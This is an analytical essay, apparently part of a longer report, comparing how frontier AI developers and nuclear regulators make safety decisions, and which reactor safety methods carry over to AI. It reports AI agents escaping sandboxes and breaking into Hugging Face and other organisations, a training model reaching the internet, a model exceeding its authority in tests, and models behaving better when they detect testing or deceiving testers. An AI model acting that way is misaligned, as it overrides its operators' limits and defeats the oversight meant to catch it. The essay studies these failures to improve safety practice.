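Developers test a model at intervals during training and again before release. A finding that a model can't do something is only useful if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, which is why the policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* call for tests that bring out a model's full abilities. (METR is a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

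Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 1 attempt in 10. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail. Someone who tries ten times, and can tell a good answer from a bad one, has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = about 65 per cent

of getting at least one success. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy, and an entry from October 2024 acknowledges that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this sort. One round of testing had also finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. It was candid to publish them, although a regulator might not have accepted a longer deadline as the remedy for a missed one.

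A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among its limitations.

Developers publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models and some that only its staff use. The August report resembles a British safety case, with numbered claims and sub-claims. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, where misalignment means that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. The report gives four arguments for this claim, two of which support only the conclusion that the problem is "somewhat unlikely".

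Four moderate arguments can together justify a strong conclusion, just as two pumps are safer than one, provided they don't share a weakness. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might undermine more than one of the arguments. Another claim is that Anthropic has thought of all the dangers that matter, and analysts of reactor accidents have to make the same assumption about reactors. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, but this second check is hardly independent.

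OpenAI has introduced safety cases too, a method that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace to older safety-critical industries.

### Safeguards and staged access

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer can still release it with safeguards. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse. It would limit what different customers could do, use smaller AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers in real time, and search past conversations for anything the classifiers missed. It would also respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now.

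Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it aimed to build an internal system that finds them at least as well by January 2027. It declared the goal met on 6 October 2026, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages of release, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. The model is first used in research, where it runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer system. OpenAI's employees then use it for real work, and customers get it last. OpenAI calls this defence in depth. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring in the early stages, when it knows least about how the model behaves.

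OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of staged access. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. In September it classed Astra as Critical and began releasing it to a limited set of organisations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and an AFP report. Only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber abilities.

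The period before release matters more for a powerful AI model than for a photo app, because the model can do harm while only employees are using it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model carries significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees may have been using the model for weeks by the time the analysis is published, whereas a reactor operator has to submit its analysis before loading fuel.

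### Who signs

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the report is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, see the decision afterwards. They must also approve it if it depends heavily on the argument that marginal risk is low, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

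OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind uses several internal councils, according to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement, with better protection against insiders, but calls its governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

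Anthropic has also adopted some practices similar to INPO's. It shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts that stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These arrangements make it easier to speak up, but employees who do so still have to convince the company's own leaders.

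| | American power reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety | The operator, to the NRC, before the plant runs | The developer, mainly to its own executives and board |
| Who can stop work | Control-room operators, managers and the NRC | The developer; the European Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| Numerical risk limit | Guidelines of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release | None for the chance of serious harm |
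| Independent review | NRC staff, resident inspectors, an expert advisory committee and INPO | Mostly testers and reviewers whom the developer invites |
| Incident reporting | To the NRC, within hours for serious events | To authorities in California and the EU for the most serious events; otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Control of changes | Eight tests decide whether the operator needs permission first | The developer decides, and can also change its policy |
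| Operator qualification | Examinations, simulator training and a personal licence | No licence required |

Of the differences between nuclear and AI safety decisions, AI developers' lack of a numerical risk limit is the easiest to excuse. Reactor analysts have failure rates for pumps and valves, and their estimates of total risk are still uncertain. AI developers lack comparable data, so a developer that announced a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would mostly be guessing.

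A more serious difference is who can change the rules. A reactor operator can alter its plant but not rule 50.59, whereas Anthropic can revise its own policy. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The board has to approve each new version, which Anthropic publishes with a list of the changes. Most of the changes were small, except one in February 2026.

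### The promise to stop

Anthropic had promised in its earlier policy to delay a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. The company would no longer hold back a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

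Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI had similarly written in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

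The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make later agreements between laboratories and governments harder to reach. He gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. In a second post, he described the new policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments.

The argument about careless competitors may well be correct. But Anthropic's old promise was a limit set in advance, like a reactor's technical specifications, and the company removed it as its models were approaching the thresholds. In February it wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold.

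Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The second condition is hard to meet because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic missed

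In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

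OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and extended its monitoring to all frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). When it replayed the July records through the new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than detecting an unfamiliar escape because the engineers who built the system knew what it had to catch.

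A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in the new isolation and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating the alarm three minutes later.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. Anthropic had missed the earliest case for about three months. If OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search for such cases, the warning passed between competitors in days, whereas the stuck-valve warning after Davis-Besse never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

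All of these incidents happened during testing or training. A review just before release, however strict, would have come too late to prevent them.

### Pauses, and a threshold that Anthropic met

Both companies stopped work as a result. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people couldn't proceed until their runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes". *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. It also describes a new central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of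 an order.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees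 to safety and security work.

Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it had a strong reason not to slow down. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading doesn't show what investors think of a delay. Google didn't wait, and had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

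Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on later ones, and compared the wait to a reactor's control rod. It is closer to a hold point, but it ends after a fixed time whether or not anyone has learned enough. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it, which would remove much of that weakness.

The wait is a response to the AI research threshold, and Anthropic had some trouble telling whether it had reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's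 finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, roughly double the earlier rate. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence.

In a filing for investors, Anthropic then wrote that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted it hadn't always recognised faster progress immediately. On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is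 about where the research is going.

A control-room crew can read the pressure from a gauge and compare it with a written limit, whereas Anthropic needed months of argument and an outside review to decide whether it was over its limit. To its credit, it based its decision on what it expected, before any released model had met the threshold. The delay three weeks later suggests that the threshold still has some influence on its decisions, even without a promise to stop.

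### Which outside checks are law?

METR's review was voluntary. METR takes donations but is not paid by the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. It had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the many redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that details of what speeds up research would help others go faster too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full). His defence is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

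Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the report omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The trustees can also ask for a review. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the threshold, so the November decision doesn't obviously trigger the requirement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

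The law sets some of developers' safety duties. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce the models' risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and order a model off the market. Developers can choose whether to sign a code of practice that sets out one way to comply.

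OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and the framework applies mainly to models already released. OpenAI (2026) notes that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. In practice, these laws make developers publish a plan and keep to it, but don't require them to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before customers use it.

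In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that American law go further, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that such a plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that if only rich laboratories can afford to follow the rules, those laboratories will be able to shape them. The Japanese regulators' closeness to TEPCO before Fukushima gives some support to his first point. But that is a reason to want a more independent regulator, because companies that make their own safety decisions are even less independent.

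Outside groups also assess the developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic the best overall mark, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. These marks predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. A reactor designer would face the same criticism for promising "adequate" pumps without saying how often they could fail.

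### Worse than Chernobyl?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has accused AI laboratories of falling below even the safety standard of Chernobyl. The case for this is that the Soviet designers understood their machine better, not that AI has killed more people. They knew the physics of a chain reaction, could work out which conditions were dangerous, and knew about the control-rod fault years before the explosion. Nobody can calculate from the numbers inside a frontier model what it will do in a new situation. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

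The best reply is that OpenAI acted once a fault came to light, whereas the Soviet designers left the control rods as they were. OpenAI rebuilt its isolation and monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, published a report on the attack, and let outsiders investigate. The failures so far have also been small enough to learn from, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. When a model's risk is that low, a developer can survive its mistakes and correct them.

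Yudkowsky is right about understanding, and the laboratories have so far been better than the Soviet designers at admitting and correcting faults. This advantage depends on failures staying small. OpenAI's control can stop a training run within 35 seconds, but it can't stop a stolen copy of the model.

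## Which reactor safety methods can be applied to AI, and which cannot?

AI developers already use methods from older hazardous industries. OpenAI calls its staged releases defence in depth, and Anthropic's Risk Report resembles a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI policy that draw on nuclear history and sorts them into four groups. Three deal with the early years of atomic technology, rivalry between states, and international treaties and agencies. Only the fourth, which is fairly recent, deals with safety rules within a country. The proposals in this group would require AI developers to show that risks stay below limits fixed in advance, and they use the NRC and the FAA as models for a regulator. Some also include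 incident reporting, or liability rules like those for nuclear operators.

Hatz found this fourth group optimistic. She also argues that the comparison can be useful where it fails. For example, writers who considered an IAEA for AI often concluded that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. But reactor methods may work only because engineers understand reactors. People who know both fields disagree about whether AI developers can use these methods without a similar understanding of AI.

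### What engineers know before the first attempt

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, set out the problem in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026). He doesn't claim to be an expert on high-reliability engineering, but he worked for several years at a firm where colleagues built equipment that must not fail. He describes four things such engineers have.

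- They know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about. A sensor, for example, must report one quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated error.
- They know the conditions it will meet, including heat, vibration and people trying to sabotage it.
- They have a model that starts from the tolerances of the parts and predicts how the whole device will perform, including what happens when parts fail.
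- They run tests to check the model. If it predicts that a bridge will sag 4 centimetres under a lorry and the bridge sags 7, the bridge has held, but the engineers have missed something.

Byrnes argues that a general AI doing open-ended work meets none of these conditions. He imagines an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Similarly, the AI would be valuable because its owner wouldn't know what it ought to do next. It would work in a world that other AIs were changing, which no safe test could reproduce.

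Yet Byrnes considers these practices the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time. The solar probe's sensor was one example, because nobody could test it in the corona beforehand. If AI systems get the chance to take power irreversibly, people won't get a second attempt either. He concludes that developers need a kind of engineering that nobody knows how to do for AI. He guesses that the specification would have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, and he doubts that AI companies have the culture, the time or even the wish to do this.

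The argument is convincing for general AI if the first serious failure is also the last. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI could fix its isolation measures afterwards. Byrnes would reply that we can learn little about large failures from small ones. He writes that if physicists fear a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on. His analogy assumes that smaller tests give no warning of the disaster. Some AI failures clearly do give warning, but nobody can promise that all of them will.

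### A specification hundreds of pages long

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written on Twitter in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. Achiam thought that people worried about human extinction from AI were very foolish to reject these practices. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out, for each use of an AI system, how it should behave and how much error is acceptable.

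AI companies now write something like a specification for their models. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that much of the safety work on chatbots is specifying how a model should respond to requests for medical advice or help making a bioweapon, and that the specification grows as models improve. Another commenter thought that such specifications have made current models fairly easy to align.

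Byrnes objects that a longer list of rules doesn't help. He argues that an AI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that follows their spirit would need only one line telling it not to do bad things. The second claim goes too far, because a well-meaning new nurse still needs to know which drugs are dangerous together. But giving her a handbook doesn't prove that she will follow it, and Byrnes is right that nobody can yet prove that a model will follow its rules.

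Another commenter suggested the more modest aim of making a language model succeed 99.99 per cent of the time on a narrow task, just as car makers build safer cars without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes answered that this is like a car that works on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. It is reliable but not robust, because it may fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific thing in a specific situation. But they sometimes go wrong in strange situations, and after years of work nobody has made one immune to jailbreaks.

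A long task makes the difference much larger. Suppose an agent has to get 1,000 steps right in a row, and errors are independent. At 99.99 per cent per step, its chance of finishing without an error is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 90 per cent.

If unfamiliar conditions reduce this to 99 per cent per step, which still sounds good, the chance falls to

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 1 in 23,000.

Limiting an AI system to familiar conditions can work if the operator controls its inputs. A power station that uses a model to sort maintenance reports can decide which reports the model receives and send anything unusual to a person. A company that sells a general agent to millions of customers can't keep it from encountering unusual situations.

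### Where the argument for safety breaks down

Bloomfield and Rushby have worked for decades on showing that critical software is safe, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they warn that people doing the same work for AI could address the wrong risks, use methods that are too weak, or fail to explain their conclusions to the public.

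They divide the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers

1. describe the environment,
2. state what the system must do,
3. look for hazards,
4. write safety requirements,
5. check that the requirements deal with the hazards,
6. specify how the system will work,
7. build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements, and
8. assemble the whole argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no verification failure has caused an accident to a modern aircraft. They trace the accidents that have occurred mainly to step 5, as with the 737 MAX.

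AI makes the whole process difficult, for two reasons. Nobody understands a model well enough to carry out steps 6 and 7 properly, because the model learns its behaviour. The developer of a frontier model also can't do steps 1 to 5, because the model is meant for almost any use and the developer doesn't know the environment it will be used in. Steps 1 to 5 become largely feasible once somebody chooses a particular job for the model, but whoever builds the application must then do them. The operator of a power station therefore can't buy a safe model and assume that the station's own use of it will be safe.

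One recommended safeguard for AI behaviour that nobody can verify is a guard, a simple program that works like run-time assurance in aircraft. It could refuse any cooling-system settings that would take the temperature past a limit. Reactor protection works much like this, using a few measurements such as pressure and flow without needing a detailed picture of the core. But a guard is useful only where checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a short program can check a temperature but not whether a business plan is honest.

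In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby criticised AI companies for relying on weak tests and on adjustments to the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Developers now also use classifiers, isolation and monitoring, which is an improvement. But a classifier is itself a learned model, so it isn't the strongly verified guard they had in mind.

### What a refinery would tolerate

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI starts with the size of the risk. His old industry uses a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and consequence on the other. Each hazard is placed in a coloured box, and the company responds according to the colour. A well-run American oil company may tolerate an orange risk while it arranges repairs. If it can't reduce a red risk, even temporarily, it may shut down the whole plant.

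The highest risk that such companies routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. That is close to the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. If a company accepted the same number of expected deaths from larger accidents, one that killed 1,000 people could have a probability of at most

0.0001 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 10 million per year.

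For an event that killed all 8 billion people, the same rule gives a limit of about 1 in 80 trillion, and nobody could demonstrate a risk that low. The matrix therefore can't set an exact limit on extinction, but it does show how far apart the two industries are. The engineer contrasts the survey median of 5 to 10 per cent with a limit attributed to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Five per cent is nearly 17,000 times that limit.

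He admits that the comparison is rough, because the survey question was about a whole field rather than one project in one year, and because the matrix leaves out the benefits of AI. But even if the survey's 5 per cent is a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000. No well-run refinery would accept that risk of a disaster that killed a town, let alone one that killed everyone.

Mature industries also tell decision-makers the residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. He knew of no major AI laboratory that had published an estimate of this risk. Any figure would be mostly guesswork today, but a laboratory that had to give one would also have to reveal its assumptions.

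His distinction between evident failures and hidden ones, like the flat spare tyre, matters more for choosing methods. Maintenance crews find hidden failures through tests, such as operating a rarely used valve to see whether it still closes. This works because the valve behaves the same way in a test as in use. An AI model may not, because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

### Defence in depth against an attacker

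These differences affect some reactor methods much more than others. It helps to compare a frontier model with a narrow tool, meaning an AI system with one defined job, such as drafting work orders for maintenance crews.

The case for using several layers is simple. If safety depends on one technique that fails 1 time in 100, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) puts it, the total risk is 1 in 100, and no known technique is reliable enough by itself. The difficulty is the one that the two emergency pumps had. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the rest. If the shared cause defeats both barriers with probability *c*, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, then

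P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*.

Suppose a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still answers 1 in 100, and a classifier also misses 1 in 100. If these failures were independent, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both. But if 1 in 1,000 is worded in a way that fools both, about 1.1 in 1,000 get through.

Unlike pump failures, attacks on AI systems involve a deliberate search for weaknesses. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 10 per cent chance of getting past two independent safety layers, and about a 67 per cent chance if the layers share a weakness. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording and pass it on.

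AI layers may well share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Many of the programs failed together, even though they came from 23 models and were written in three programming languages. Using one model to write code, another to check it and a third to attack it gives a company less protection than it would if the models failed independently.

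Defence in depth suits a narrow tool well because the other layers can be of a completely different kind. For example, a mechanical interlock works the same way however persuasive the work order is. Frontier models also need layers, and the best are probably those that no wording can change, such as a missing network connection or a password that the model doesn't have.

### Probabilities without a failure record

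Probabilistic risk assessment can also work for a narrow tool. Say that the tool drafts 2,000 work orders a year and gets a valve number wrong in 1 of 200. The technician who checks them misses 1 wrong number in 20, and 1 missed error in 100 involves a valve that matters for safety. A dangerous error then gets through

2,000 × 1/200 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.005 times a year,

or once in 200 years. The plant can measure the tool's error rate on old work orders. The technician's rate is less certain, because it may get worse as she comes to trust the tool. If she stopped checking altogether, a dangerous error would get through once in 10 years.

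For a frontier model, analysts don't have a complete list of failures to put into the calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes people can identify failures in advance, whereas language models in open-ended use can fail in ways that conceal the error. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version in which analysts work through a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and where it could do harm, then estimate the risk of each path to harm. This may help a developer notice a danger it had overlooked. But the probabilities are largely expert opinion, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such modelling as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

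*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that nuclear engineers don't rely on probabilities alone. They also use design-basis accidents, an idea that transfers to AI better than probability estimates do. A developer can assume that a model will try to leave its sandbox, without estimating how likely that is, and then show that the sandbox would contain it. The developer still has to think of the right accidents, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that listing enough of them may be hard for AI.

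Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, prefer a method called STAMP, which Nancy Leveson developed partly because she thought accident probabilities could not be known. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and look for ways those losses could happen. Kroll and colleagues say that how well this works for AI is still an open question.

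### Arguments that invite attack

A safety case can be useful even when the evidence is poor, because it shows where the weaknesses are. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people writing one to list every doubt they can think of, known as a defeater, and then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also want assessors to judge separately how safe the system is and how confident they are in that assessment. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

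The most convincing safety cases rest on what a system can't do. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't hold enough fissile material, and that is a much stronger argument than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. Likewise, a work-order tool with no connection to the valves can't open them, and its owner can build much of the safety case on facts like this.

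A frontier model with a web browser and access to a company's files can take many different actions, so its safety case depends mostly on which ones it takes. The evidence for that comes from tests, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that tests of a system nobody understands give very low confidence. If a model doesn't deceive its testers in 10,000 tests, no accepted theory lets us conclude that it won't deceive customers. A safety case is therefore a good way to organise doubts about a frontier model, but it can't yet prove that the model is safe.

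### Near misses

Near-miss reporting is the easiest method to apply to AI, because people can record what a model did without understanding how it works. A power station could already add its AI tool's errors to its condition reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors check whether an AI company's staff actively search for weaknesses, as well as whether the company has a safety policy. Ortega, an author in Hatz's review, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that a company cannot decide after an embarrassing incident that it was too minor to report.

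The system catches only failures that somebody notices, and repairing an AI model needs more care than repairing a reactor. A plant can fix a leaking pump by replacing the seal, but if a model deceives its testers, training it until it passes the test may only hide the problem. It is safer to close the gap that the model exploited and to keep some tests out of training so that they can still reveal problems.

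### Authority to stop

Stopping a narrow tool is easy as long as people can still do its job by hand. A developer can halt a frontier model's training run, but the model is harder to stop once customers depend on it or someone has stolen a copy. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable because it is far simpler than the model.

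Somebody still has to be willing to use the switch. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the hazards of AI companies. They argue that letting people raise concerns isn't enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that such concerns will stop the work. They give Google's error budget as a good example (one of the four works at Google), because managers commit to it in advance and it is deliberately hard to override. A reactor crew has the legal authority to shut the reactor down. Nothing technical prevents governments from giving similar authority to people outside an AI company.

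| Method | Narrow AI tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Works well with layers that don't use AI | Worth having, but layers may share weaknesses that attackers can find |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Works if the plant measures error rates in real conditions | Helps to find and rank dangers; the totals are mostly opinion |
| Safety case | Can rest largely on what the tool is unable to do | Organises the doubts, but can't yet prove safety |
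| Near-miss reporting | Can start at once | Can start at once, but misses hidden failures |
| Independent authority to stop | Easy if people can do the job without the tool | Possible before release; depends mainly on law and company rules |

### When a method becomes a ritual

Companies can adopt all five methods without becoming safer. In *Safety culture for AI is important*, David Manheim warns that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety, and mentions car makers that cheated on emissions tests.

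He sees several reasons why a safety culture is hard to build in AI. People in the field don't agree on what the dangers are. Pilots who skip a checklist endanger themselves, but AI staff seldom feel the consequences of their own lapses, because most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on someone else. Checklists and drills suit familiar problems such as a leaking pump, and most AI risks are unfamiliar. The field also took its habits from universities, where few researchers expect their work to be dangerous, and from start-ups, which value speed.

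Manheim says that nuclear operators and airlines, unlike AI companies, stop everything if there is a safety problem. Davis-Besse shows that this is too generous to the nuclear industry, but Manheim is probably right that AI companies can't simply copy its routines. He still thinks audits and risk analysis help where people want to be safe.

Kroll and colleagues argue that a company can't install a safety culture the way it installs software. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate, a common suggestion, had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or the rest of the group considered it a formality. They also found little research on whether the documents that AI developers write about their data and models improve safety.

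Their best example is Silicon Valley Bank, which had a risk department, a risk model and a stress test. The test showed that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank, and the department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

Kroll and colleagues would disagree with Byrnes and MIRI about which dangers matter, since they regard talk of future AI catastrophes as a distraction from present harm. But they share the worry that companies will follow safety procedures only for show. One way to tell is to ask, before a safety review begins, which result would stop the release. If nobody can name one, the review is a formality, even if it closely follows nuclear practice.

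## What is AI allowed to do in nuclear plants today?

Most of the AI in American nuclear plants helps people find, sort and write documents. According to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in early October 2026 that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to adopt AI that year, and most did. Adoption is weak evidence of how much they rely on it, because a plant where three engineers occasionally use AI to search old reports would presumably count the same as one that puts every defect report through AI.

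### From document search to weld inspection

Nuclear plants keep records of nearly everything done to them. Diablo Canyon in California has more than 2 billion pages of these records, so an engineer can spend hours finding out whether a pump has leaked before.

NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, is meant to shorten the search. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the start-up Atomic Canyon developed and tested it with INPO, the trade association NEI and the Electric Power Research Institute. One part of NIVA answers questions from rules, standards and technical reports. Another finds past events by meaning, so a search for a stuck valve can turn up a report that says the valve "failed to close". The answers cite their sources, so an engineer can open the original and check whether it was misquoted, but she can't tell from the citations whether the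 search missed a relevant document.

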